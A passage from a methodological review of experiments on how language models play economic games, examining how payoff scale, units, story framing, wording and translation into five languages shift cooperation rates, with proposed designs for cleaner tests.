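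They also suggest that some of the differences between models come from the companies' training methods, which shape how a model follows instructions. That could explain why Grok and Claude differ, but not which part of the prompt each responds to. Comparing an open-weight model before and after this training would show whether the training matters.

### Two tests in which rescaling did little

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied a single-round dilemma in which the prompt gives a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making is to the model's own. Players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A model might read the percentage as the chance that the other player will switch from defection to cooperation if the model does. Switching then has an expected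 payoff of 2 times that chance, compared with 1 for continuing to defect, so switching is better when the chance is above 50%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes these values to 20 times the chance and 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%.

Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B did switch from defection to cooperation as the stated similarity rose. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or by 10 did not qualitatively change their behaviour or that of the other two models tested, one of which was Claude Haiku 4.5. But when Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, the threshold fell to 20%, because switching now had an expected payoff of 5 times the chance. The three models then cooperated nearly always from a similarity of 10% to 30% upwards, compared with 60% to 80% under the original payoffs.

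This result conflicts less with the ten-scale experiment than it seems to. Kundu and colleagues only enlarged the payoffs, which all remained whole numbers. Over the comparable range of the ten-scale experiment, from scale 1 to scale 10, Claude's rate varied by 3 points and no other model's rate varied by much more than 10. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers per condition, too few to detect differences of that size.

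The experiments also differed in whether the models reasoned in writing before answering. Kundu and colleagues had their models reason step by step, and writing out the comparison can reveal that the factor of ten cancels. Han and colleagues report about 80,000 output tokens for the 40,000 decisions each model made, or about two tokens per decision, which leaves no room for written reasoning. Reasoning may therefore protect against effects of scale, but the comparison cannot establish this because the experiments also differ in their games, stories and payoffs. Running the ten-scale experiment with and without step-by-step reasoning would test the effect of reasoning directly.

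The prompt ladder of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos appears to conflict with the ten-scale experiment too. Rescaling made little difference to their three larger models while the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". But all three started at 100% cooperation, so the test could only have detected a fall, and the word "Cooperate" may have encouraged cooperation enough to hide any effect of the numbers. Han and colleagues used neutral names for the moves, and most of their rates could move in either direction. The ladder also only doubled the payoffs, which is a small change. Between scales 1 and 2, Han and colleagues' five models changed by only 1 to 10 points.

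Llama-3-8B, which had room to cooperate more, did so after the rescaling, but its runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had the model always give its most likely word, it cooperated in every round with both sets of payoffs. The ladder has no pair of prompts that call the moves "Circle" and "Square" and differ only in payoff scale. Such a pair would show whether the numbers matter more without the loaded words.

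So far, the large effects come from one repeated game with one story. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and Grok was run without reasoning. The results show that the scale can greatly change play, but they don't provide an estimate of the effect on a frontier model that reasons before it answers.

### Half a dollar or fifty cents

A multiplier changes both the printed number and the apparent stake. Changing the units can change the number without changing the stake, because 0.5 dollars and 50 cents are the same amount. The four versions below use the penalties from scales 0.1, 10 and 1000.

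| Version | Penalties as printed | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake, in dollars | 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 dollars | 1 dollar |
| Small stake, in cents | 0, 20, 60 and 100 cents | 1 dollar |
| Large stake, in dollars | 0, 20, 60 and 100 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Large stake, in cents | 0, 2000, 6000 and 10000 cents | 100 dollars |

If a model responds only to the amount of money, its cooperation rate will be the same in both small-stake versions and the same in both large-stake versions. If it responds only to the printed numbers, its rate will be the same in the second and third versions, because they differ only in the words "cents" and "dollars".

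Comparing the two small-stake versions is a stricter test than multiplying the penalties. A player who dislikes betrayal may reasonably behave differently when the penalties grow a hundredfold. But that dislike is no reason to treat 50 cents differently from half a dollar, so a shift between these two versions cannot be a sensible response to the stakes.

The word "cents" may itself suggest that little is at stake, so the test needs a second pair of units. Years and months would suit the interrogation story. At scale 0.25, penalties of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years become 0, 6, 18 and 30 months.

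Decimal notation needs a separate comparison that keeps the amount and the unit fixed. A tester can print the same penalties as "20" and "20.0", or write them out in words. Han and colleagues also propose a version with no numbers, in which the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. A model may still reason with numbers when the prompt has none. When Kundu and colleagues tried such a version of their own game, the models filled in payoffs as they reasoned, usually the standard ones for the prisoner's dilemma.

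Testing at several scales is affordable, since Han and colleagues paid about $4 to $67 per model for the full set of 2,000 games. A smaller test should still include at least one scale with every payoff below 1, because some of the largest changes occurred there. It should also report each model's rates separately.

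## Changing the story around the game

The same payoff table can describe a business meeting, an arms race or a favour between friends. The easiest way to write such versions is to keep the story and the payoffs in separate texts. Lorè and Heydari wrote five stories and four lists of payoffs and combined each story with each list to make twenty prompts, so all five versions of a game had identical payoff sentences. But a story that has to fit four games can't explain where the payoffs come from. In the business story, for example, the chief executives choose between strategies "C" and "D", each with unspecified benefits and risks.

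A writer can instead build the payoffs into the plot, so that mutual defection is a price war and mutual cooperation is a shared market. Such stories are closer to the requests people make to models, but readers have to infer the payoffs and may infer different ones.

Both methods can add things that the payoff table leaves out. Friends may care about each other's payoffs. Colleagues will meet again, even if the prompt says they choose only once. Social norms may also apply, and they do not always favour cooperation. For example, two shops that cooperate by keeping their prices high are running a cartel. The moves may also affect outsiders, such as the shops' customers, who have no payoffs in a two-player table. Any of these may give a player a good reason to act differently, so a tester has to look for them before treating two stories as versions of the same game.

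### Five stories, four games

Lorè and Heydari's experiment, a 2023 preprint that a journal published the following year, is an early test of this kind. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each answered every prompt 300 times, which gives 6,000 decisions per model. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, the stag hunt and the harmony game. In the stories, the players were

- delegates of two nations at a summit;
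- chief executives of two firms at a business meeting;
- heads of two leading companies, each choosing an environmental policy;
- teammates who each want a promotion;
- friends choosing between two codes of conduct.

Every story describes a single encounter. The prompts asked the models to think step by step but also to answer with one letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

The preprint shows the cooperation rates as bar charts. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the values for two of the stories off the published charts. The table gives their approximate readings in per cent.

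| Model | Game | Business meeting | Friends | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | 8.7 | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Snowdrift | 13.0 | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stag hunt | 16.7 | 33.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Harmony game | 19.0 | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4 | Snowdrift | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4 | Stag hunt | 81.7 | 99.7 | 18.0 |
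| GPT-4 | Harmony game | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMa-2 | Prisoner's dilemma | 3.3 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| LLaMa-2 | Snowdrift | 14.0 | 93.0 | 79.0 |
| LLaMa-2 | Stag hunt | 56.7 | 100 | 43.3 |
| LLaMa-2 | Harmony game | 86.0 | 100 | 14.0 |

In the business story, GPT-4 always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift and mostly cooperated in the other two games. In the friends story, it cooperated almost every time in all four games, so the payoffs made no visible difference. This may be because the friends prompt gave it a different goal.

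The environmental story is a better comparison with the business meeting, because the player's goal is still the company's own advantage, including its public image. GPT-4 cooperated significantly more in the prisoner's dilemma with this story than with the summit, business or promotion stories, and for LLaMa-2 it was the second most cooperative story after the friends. GPT-3.5 cooperated less with it than with the friends or the summit. The prompt mentions far-reaching consequences for the industry's environmental practices and smaller firms that will copy the decision, so the extra cooperation from GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 may be due to concern for outsiders, but it may also be due to concern for the company's image.

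Lorè and Heydari also asked for reasons in a few cases. When GPT-4 explained why it cooperated with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, one reason it gave was that the choice would happen only once, so it couldn't adjust later. A single round normally counts against cooperation, because it rules out retaliation. GPT-4 evidently assumed that the friendship would continue after the game. A few explanations can't establish how the model made its 300 choices, but they do show that calling the game a "one-time event" doesn't reliably stop a model from considering what happens afterward.

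### What the dominance analysis measures

Lorè and Heydari used dominance analysis to compare the influence of stories and games. They described each decision with nine yes-or-no variables, one for each story and each game, and fitted a statistical model to predict the decision from each of the 511 possible selections of these variables. A variable's score is the average improvement in the prediction from adding it to a selection.

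For GPT-3.5, all five stories scored higher than any of the games. For GPT-4, the games scored higher than the stories, except for the friends' story, which came second overall. For LLaMa-2, the friends' story came first, and the other stories and games alternated below it. Lorè and Heydari concluded that context matters more than the game for GPT-3.5, while the game matters more for GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

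The scores of all nine variables add up to the quality of the full prediction, where 1 is perfect. The total is about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4. So although the story influenced GPT-3.5 more than the game did, both influences were weak. GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the prompt, even in the harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant move.

The comparison also depends on which stories are in the set. One story had a huge effect on GPT-4 and four had much smaller effects, so the average score for stories was low. If Lorè and Heydari had replaced two of the professional settings with a wedding and a family dinner, that average might have been higher than the average for games. Each story also gets a single score, so the score for the friends story combines an effect of 99 points in snowdrift with no effect in the harmony game. The plain table of rates by story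 and game is more informative, and testers should publish it first.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models themselves, so their paper adds no evidence to Lorè and Heydari's. They report that the friends' story raises cooperation by 30.7 points on average, but the differences in the table average 43.8 points. They multiplied the differences by 0.7 as a precaution, and they chose that factor rather than estimating it. They usefully point out that a model can pass a story test by ignoring the game. On their scale, where 1 means identical play under both stories, GPT-3.5 scores 0.97 and GPT-4 scores 0.65, but GPT-3.5 does well only because it rarely cooperates with anyone.

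### Thousands of stories from one table

Five stories are too few to show which feature of a story matters. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used a factorial survey, a social science method in which researchers systematically vary several features of a short story. The stories had ten topics, such as sporting events and world politics in the fifth century. The players were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances, and the setting was either real or imaginary. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations, based on the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, with instructions to leave the numbers out. It wrote ten stories at a time and was given one-line summaries of its earlier ones, because it had started to repeat its plots when asked for more.

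GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B then played each story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B. The prompt told them to ignore any future consequences.

The relationship between the players affected how often every model cooperated. GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies, 61% with neutral acquaintances and 44% with enemies, and Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. Claude cooperated 65% of the time with allies and 53% with acquaintances. The topic made a larger difference for Llama, which cooperated in 26% of the stories about sport and 75% of those about world politics in the twenty-first century.

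GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both the real and the imaginary world. But among allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in the imaginary one. Other combinations must have shifted in the opposite direction for the averages to match, so a tester who used only one topic could have reported a large effect of fiction in either direction.

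Swapping the options changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and in 21% for GPT-4o, usually towards less cooperation when cooperation was option B. The swap changes letter and position together, so it can't separate their effects, but showing both versions keeps the bias out of the averages.

The sample story that Robinson and Burden print shows a weakness in these results. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each decide whether to lend on strict or flexible terms. If both are strict, they achieve moderate success in promoting economic stability. If only the World Bank is flexible, it gains a short-term boost to its reputation. The story is a prisoner's dilemma only if the Bank values that boost more than the moderate success. A reader who ranks them the other way faces a different game, in which being strict is the best response to a strict partner. The story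 also describes the two as friendly associates since the 1940s, which suggests that they will deal with each other again, and the countries that borrow from them have a great deal at stake but are not players in the game.

A cooperation rate from such stories therefore depends on both what a model would do in a prisoner's dilemma and how it interprets the plot. Averaging over many stories removes accidental differences but not systematic ones. If the model that writes the stories tends to give allies weaker reasons to betray each other than it gives enemies, the payoffs differ between the two groups, and averaging over 100 stories per combination won't remove that difference.

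Robinson and Burden's analysis suggests that models' decisions depend on the details of a story as well as its labels (the topic, relationship, world and order of the options). A program given only the labels predicted the decisions correctly 70% to 74% of the time. For Llama, a program given a numerical summary of the whole text was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the labels alone.

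### Putting the payoffs on display

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when numerical payoffs are added to stories that already imply them. It compared three versions of its games: a story without numbers, the same story with the numbers added, and the numbers alone.

GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 also graded each story for realism and for whether the outcomes matched the intended game, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed. Because the same model wrote and graded the stories, it could miss the same error both times. Two people also sorted 30 of the stories by game without seeing the numbers, and they agreed with each other on 26.

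With the story alone, fifteen models cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas on average. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Adding the numbers moved play towards self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, the share of play that matched a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models, while the share that maximised the two players' total payoff fell by 10.6 points.

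The second measure fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The third version gave only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with no story. The models chose defection, the equilibrium move, at a mean rate of 0.912, up from roughly half. The standard deviation was 0.218, which is large for a rate that cannot exceed 1, so some results must have been far below the mean. If showing the payoffs had about the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma as in the two games combined, it explains only a small part of the increase in defection, and removing the story explains most of it.

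Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs bring out a more self-interested style of reasoning, but there are at least two other explanations. The numbers could clarify a ranking of outcomes that the story left vague, although the weapons story already identifies the minister's best and worst outcomes. They could also narrow the player's attention to the two parties whose payoffs are shown. The weapons story mentions accidental escalation and moral costs, which concern many people besides the two ministers. Without the story, there are no outsiders to harm, so a model that cooperated for their sake no longer has that reason to cooperate.

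A tester could separate these explanations by writing prompts with and without a story. Each would come in two versions, one giving the payoffs as numbers and the other ranking each player's outcomes in words, from best to worst. If the ranking has the same effect as the numbers, the models were responding to clearer information about the payoffs. If only the numbers reduce cooperation, the numerical format itself matters, perhaps because it makes the task look like a textbook exercise.

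The benchmark also includes coordination games, in which two players succeed if they pick the same option. When the payoffs were shown and both players saw the options in the same order, the models succeeded 85% of the time. Shuffling the order lowered that rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the agreement that seemed to be based on the story therefore came from both players picking the first option.

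### One vote in two wordings

A frame can also change without a new setting or new characters. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a vote between options A and B in two ways. In this vote, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B survives only if enough others also choose B.

| | Stated in the first wording | Stated in the second wording |
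|---|---|---|
| A voters | They survive | Nothing separate |
| B voters, if B is in the minority | They die | They die |
| Everyone, if B has a majority | Nothing | They survive |

The researchers tested each wording 20 times on each of 82 models from 11 families. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and in 68.8% with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The Claude models chose A in every usable answer to the first wording and B in every usable answer to the second, although at least a quarter of their answers to each wording were unusable. DeepSeek's models changed least, with the share choosing B rising from 25% to 35%.

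The models answered at a low randomness setting, so the 20 answers from each model partly repeat each other, and the 1,640 answers per wording amount to fewer than 1,640 independent observations. The agreement across families is more persuasive, because ten of the eleven shifted towards B by at least 37 points.

Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, which is nearly right, although the second doesn't cover an exact tie and only the first says that every living human votes. The first also says outright that A is safe, whereas a reader of the second has to notice that no outcome kills an A voter. Only the second mentions that everyone can survive together. In both versions, a player who cares only about surviving has no reason to choose B, since its only advantage is helping to protect other B voters.

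A model might therefore switch to B because the second wording draws attention to the common good, or because the model has missed that A is safe. To tell these apart, a tester can put both facts into both prompts and change only which one comes first. If the shift disappears, the original effect came from what each wording left out. Wang and Zhang also proposed that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, but their experiment can't test this because it has no condition in which the models communicate.

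### A stable pattern can hide a shift

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, report a milder result from a repeated public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined either a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't, then contributed between 0 and 20 tokens to its pool. The program multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. The standard prompt explains these rules without a story and suggests no goal.

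The researchers defined free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69.3% of its decisions. When the researchers retested both models with a narrative version of the prompt, the main patterns of sustained cooperation and defection largely held.

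This supports a claim about the type of behaviour but provides little evidence about its amount. If a story cut o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 50%, the model would still look like a defector next to Llama, but a framing test should record the shift of 19 percentage points. Llama's average was already close to the maximum of 20, so a story that encourages cooperation had almost no room to raise it. Such a story is a fair test only for a model that does not already cooperate nearly all the time.

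### Writing stories that differ in one respect

Lorè and Heydari's business and friends stories differ in the relationship, the goal, what the players choose and the tone of the closing advice. No analysis of the results can determine which of these differences produced the 99-point shift. The business prompt says that the two firms have neutral relations, and changing only "neutral" to "friendly" would have tested the effect of the relationship much more precisely. Even that edit would suggest future dealings between the firms, so the prompt would also need to say that there will be none.

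The following prompt does both. It uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, multiplied by 100, and its two versions differ only in the words in brackets.

> A research company asks you and one other person to choose a plan, North or South. You both choose once, at the same time, and you cannot communicate. If you both choose North, you each receive 300 dollars. If you both choose South, you each receive 100 dollars. If you choose different plans, the one who chose South receives 500 dollars and the one who chose North receives nothing. The other person is [a stranger to you / a close friend of yours]. They do not know that you are the other player, and they will never find out. Your aim is to receive as much money as you can.

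The friend will never know who the other player was, so they can't repay a kindness, resent a betrayal or cooperate out of loyalty. Both versions end by giving the model the same goal, and South is the best choice for that goal whatever the other person does. A model that follows the goal will choose South equally often in both versions. If it chooses North more often with the friend, the likely cause is the friendship, since the prompt rules out reputation and repayment.

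The same text can then test whether it matters that the other person will find out later. The tester replaces "they will never find out" with "they will find out tomorrow", and keeps the claim that the other person does not know who is playing unless the test is meant to cover that too. In an invented example, a model cooperates 10% of the time with a stranger and 40% with a friend when the choice stays secret, and 15% and 75% when it will be revealed. Friendship adds 30 percentage points under secrecy and 60 without it, so half of the larger effect appears only when the friend will find out.

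Changing the first sentence can make the game affect people other than the players. If "a research company" becomes "a children's hospital", and the money comes from its budget, the hospital pays 600 dollars when both players choose North and 200 when both choose South. Concern for the patients is now a reason to defect by choosing South. A model that chooses North less often in this version may be more considerate than one that doesn't, even though its cooperation rate is lower.

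One pair of stories is not enough, because Robinson and Burden's results varied so much with the topic. A tester should make the same edit in perhaps twenty settings, run each with the moves in both orders, and calculate the difference between the two versions of each setting before averaging. If a model writes the stories, it should write each one only once, and the tester should change the relationship by hand to keep the rest of the plot fixed. Where the payoffs are part of the plot, someone who has not seen the payoff table should rank the four outcomes for each player in both versions. If the rankings differ between versions, the edit has changed the game as well as the story.

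## Translating the game

A translated test gives a model the same game in two or more languages and compares its choices. The payoffs, the number of rounds and the opponent stay the same, and only the text around the numbers changes. Translators try to change the wording without changing the content, but they rarely succeed.

Game theorists writing in English call one of the moves "defect", which is a technical word. A French translator can write "faire défection", which is just as technical, or "trahir", which means "to betray". Neutral labels such as "Option A" avoid this choice, but a translator may still have to choose a word for "you". Vietnamese speakers usually pick one that fits the other person's age and standing, and "bạn", a common neutral choice in written instructions, also means "friend". Since models cooperate more in stories about friends, the choice of pronoun could affect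 the result.

Templates in different languages also diverge when a team corrects a sentence in the English prompt and forgets to update the others. A native speaker who then checks only the Arabic text will find it fluent and won't notice that its instructions differ from the English ones.

### FAIRGAME's five languages

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presented a program for running such tests, and Han and colleagues later reused its templates. The tester puts the payoffs, the number of rounds and the players' characters in a settings file, and writes a separate description of the game in each language. The program fills in the numbers, asks both players for a move and adds the result to the history. The numbers therefore stay identical across languages, but the program can't check the sentences around them.

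The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (which their table of settings lists as GPT-4) in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They translated the English templates by machine, and a native speaker edited each one. The models played ten-round games against copies of themselves:

- the penalty version of the prisoner's dilemma that Han and colleagues later rescaled, in which mutual cooperation costs each player 2 and mutual defection 6;
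- a "harsh" variant, in which mutual cooperation costs 5 and mutual defection 8;
- a "mild" variant, in which they cost 2 and 8;
- the Battle of the Sexes, with 10 points for the player whose favourite event both choose, 7 for the other player, and nothing for either if they choose differently.

The experiment produced 72,000 decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, penalties were generally lower in English, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude when the prompt omitted the number of rounds. They stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral, and varied more in French and Arabic. In the Battle of the Sexes, all four models cooperated more in French than in the other languages.

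These comparisons use total penalties, which are only a rough guide to cooperation. In the standard dilemma, a pair's combined penalty per round is 4 when both players cooperate, 12 when both defect and 10 when only one cooperates. Over ten rounds, a pair that cooperates together in five and defects together in five collects 80. A pair in which exactly one player cooperates in every round collects 100, although its cooperation rate is also 50%. A language with higher penalties may therefore have less cooperation, or just more rounds in which the players' moves don't match.

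Buscemi and colleagues also gave each model a score for cross-language inconsistency. They calculated how much its average results varied between languages under each set of conditions, averaged this variance over the conditions, and divided by the largest value for any model. The most inconsistent model therefore always scores 1, even if its results barely differ between languages. Erratic play also raises the score, because averages of a few noisy runs differ by chance. Mistral was the least consistent across languages, but in the prisoner's dilemma it also varied most between repetitions of the same game. To separate the effect of language from erratic play, a tester can shuffle the language labels among the runs many times and see how large the score becomes by chance.

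### Two follow-ups

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used an extended version of the program to run a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In each of ten rounds, three copies of a model each decided whether to put 10 points into a pool, which the program multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared equally. Cooperation tended to start higher in English and fall more steeply in Vietnamese. The gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points and was widest for GPT-4o.

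That gap appeared only among players whose prompt described them as cooperative. Players described as selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language. This may be because the Vietnamese word for "cooperative" is weaker than the English one or suggests something else. Every player in the original FAIRGAME experiment also had a translated character line, so a difference between languages there may come from that word. Running the experiment without the line would test this.

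Huynh and colleagues conclude that all their models cooperated substantially more in English than in Vietnamese, but they also report virtually identical rates for Mistral. Mistral scored lowest on their scale of cross-language inconsistency, although it had scored highest in the original experiment. The two experiments used different games and sets of languages, so neither score describes a fixed property of the model.

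The other follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with or without exchanging one message before each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages lowered Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English conditions but raised them in Vietnamese, though its average penalties were still lowest in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally had slightly higher penalties with messages in all three languages.

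Llama's results were different in the Battle of the Sexes. Its rewards in Vietnamese were the same or better with messages, but in English and Arabic they were often slightly better without them. Buscemi and colleagues warn that these results are unstable, partly because this game had only a third as many runs. They still conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is too broad because the result holds for only one model in two languages.

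Messages also make the translation harder to control, because the models now write part of each other's prompts, and a tester can't check that part before the experiment as they can a template. Comparing the messages afterwards is also difficult, because their length in characters depends partly on the writing system. The Vietnamese messages were the longest in characters, probably because of how the language is written, and Arabic writing usually omits short vowels.

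### Five languages at ten scales

Han and colleagues ran their ten-scale experiment in all five languages. The table shows each model's average cooperation rate across the ten scales, in per cent, calculated from the rates they published for each language.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.2 | 79.8 | 71.1 | 46.2 | 73.5 |
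| French | 43.4 | 66.1 | 72.6 | 36.5 | 79.5 |
| Vietnamese | 23.5 | 56.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 | 84.0 |
| Chinese | 57.3 | 54.6 | 71.4 | 46.3 | 60.2 |
| Arabic | 42.0 | 45.8 | 84.3 | 42.3 | 59.3 |

The language in which a model cooperates most differs from model to model. Claude cooperates most in Chinese and least in Vietnamese, while GPT cooperates most in English, Gemini in Arabic and Grok in Vietnamese. Qwen's rates in Vietnamese, Chinese and English are practically equal.

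Language also changed how strongly the models reacted to the scale of the penalties. The next table gives the gap between each model's highest and lowest rate across the ten scales, in percentage points.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.6 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 15.5 | 85.5 |
| French | 31.4 | 22.6 | 31.7 | 8.3 | 53.6 |
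| Vietnamese | 13.0 | 28.9 | 31.4 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Chinese | 24.5 | 41.4 | 16.2 | 8.4 | 38.1 |
| Arabic | 24.9 | 36.0 | 24.2 | 12.4 | 78.6 |

In every model, the gap is about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. Each rate behind these gaps comes from only 40 games, so chance inflates the small gaps, but a statistical test rules out chance as the whole explanation for each model. English was the most sensitive language for every model except Claude. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models react to irrelevant details mainly in languages they know less well, since English usually has the most training text.

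A comparison at a single scale can therefore mislead about which language GPT cooperates more in. At scale 0.01, where the penalties are smaller, GPT cooperated 75% of the time in French and 45% in English. At scale 1, it cooperated 55% of the time in French and 86% in English.

### A goal sentence that reverses the game

The Arabic and Chinese templates have the fault described earlier, because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. The effect is easiest to see in the payoff table, which here shows the number a player receives at scale 1.

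| Your number | Other picks Option A | Other picks Option B |
|---|---|---|
| You pick Option A | 6 | 0 |
| You pick Option B | 10 | 2 |

If a player takes the goal sentence literally and wants high numbers, the dominant move is B, which the program records as cooperation. Yet two such players would do better if they both picked A than if they both picked B. The game is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the roles of A and B swapped.

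Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time in any language. In English, it picks B in 80% of its decisions. In Arabic, if it takes the goal sentence literally, it picks A in 80% of its decisions, and the program records a cooperation rate of 20%. The tester sees a 60-point difference between the languages, although the model is equally cooperative in both. If it takes the sentence literally in half of its Arabic games, the recorded rate is 50%.

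If so, the fault should pull high cooperation rates down and low ones up. GPT's average in Arabic and Chinese is 17 points lower than its average in the other three languages, Grok's is 19 points lower, and Claude's is 14 points higher. All three moved towards 50%, as predicted. Gemini's rate, which was 73% in the other languages, should have fallen but rose by 5 points, and Qwen's barely moved. The pattern is suggestive at best, since the rates would also move towards 50% if the prompt confused the models and they chose at random.

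Han and colleagues rightly conclude that a difference in level between two of their languages can't be attributed to language alone. The effect of scale within Arabic or Chinese is still valid, because the faulty sentence is the same at every scale. A difference in sensitivity between languages remains uncertain, because the sentence may interact with the size of the numbers. The fault probably also affects the original FAIRGAME results in Arabic and Chinese, since the templates are the same.

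Leaving out both faulty templates doesn't remove the differences. GPT's average is still 23 points higher in English than in Vietnamese, Claude's is 20 points higher in French than in Vietnamese, and the same four models are still most sensitive to scale in English. Something in these texts affects play, but with only one template per language, the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the translator's choices.

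Problems with reading the model's replies can also distort a translated test. Han and colleagues' program records unreadable replies as defection, so a language whose replies are harder for it to read would look less cooperative. Gemini's records contain no unreadable replies in any language. The other models' records don't include counts by language, but the researchers checked that at most 2% of all replies in each run were unreadable.

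### Does the language carry a culture?

Huynh and colleagues propose that cultural norms tied to a prompt's language influence how a model plays. They sorted the players in the original FAIRGAME games by which of four simple rules, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, their play most resembled. The mix of rules differed between languages, a difference they call "Linguistic-Cultural Priming". The idea is plausible, since a model learns Vietnamese from texts by Vietnamese speakers, and a Vietnamese prompt may bring out the norms in those texts.

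But their paper gives two incompatible accounts of the differences. In the main text, unconditional defection is most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, it is most common in English, which the authors link to individualism, and unconditional cooperation is most common in Vietnamese, which they link to collectivist norms. The two accounts may come from different ways of labelling the play. Even so, if an explanation can fit either result, a result can support it only if researchers used the explanation to predict that result beforehand.

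The later results are also hard to explain by culture. If a language brought the same norms to every model, the models should roughly agree on which languages produce more cooperation. In Han and colleagues' data, language differences shared by all five models account for 1.5% of the variation in cooperation rates, while differences specific to particular models account for 17%. The models could disagree because each company trains on different texts, and the faulty templates could be hiding a shared pattern. But cultural norms don't easily explain why GPT cooperates more in French than in English when the penalties are hundredths of a point, and less when they are whole points. Han and colleagues do not claim a cultural mechanism.

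Three checks would test the cultural explanation fairly. The easiest is back-translation, where a second translator who has not seen the original puts the translated prompt back into English. This would have revealed, before the first run, that the goal sentence said "maximise your reward" above a table of penalties. Back-translation catches changed facts better than changes in tone, because "trahir" and "faire défection" could both come back as "defect".

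Using several independent translations per language can keep the tone of a single translation from being mistaken for an effect of the language. In an invented example, three English wordings of a prompt give cooperation rates of 62%, 70% and 75%, averaging 69%, and three Vietnamese translations give 40%, 59% and 66%, averaging 55%. A tester with only one text in each language could have found English ahead by 35 points or Vietnamese ahead by 4. Testers need several English wordings too, so that they can measure how much rates vary within English. The sample size here is three texts per language, no matter how many games the models play with each, so a convincing comparison would need more texts.

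The third check is to give the same texts to people, which Huynh and colleagues acknowledge they did not do. If Vietnamese speakers cooperate less than English speakers under these prompts, and the models show a similar gap across several translations, that would support the cultural explanation. If the people don't differ, the models can't be reproducing a human difference in this game. Randomly assigning bilingual players to one language would help separate the effect of the text from differences between the groups who read it.

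Testers also need to separate language from culture within the prompt, because people speak French in Dakar as well as in Paris. A tester can keep the French text and change only the city where the players live, then keep the city and change the language. If the model's play changes with the language but not with the city, the wording or the model's handling of French is a more likely cause than local customs.

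## Giving the player a persona

A persona is the part of a prompt that gives the model a character, such as "You are selfish" or "You are a retired nurse". It can affect play through the aim it sets, the identity it describes or its layout.

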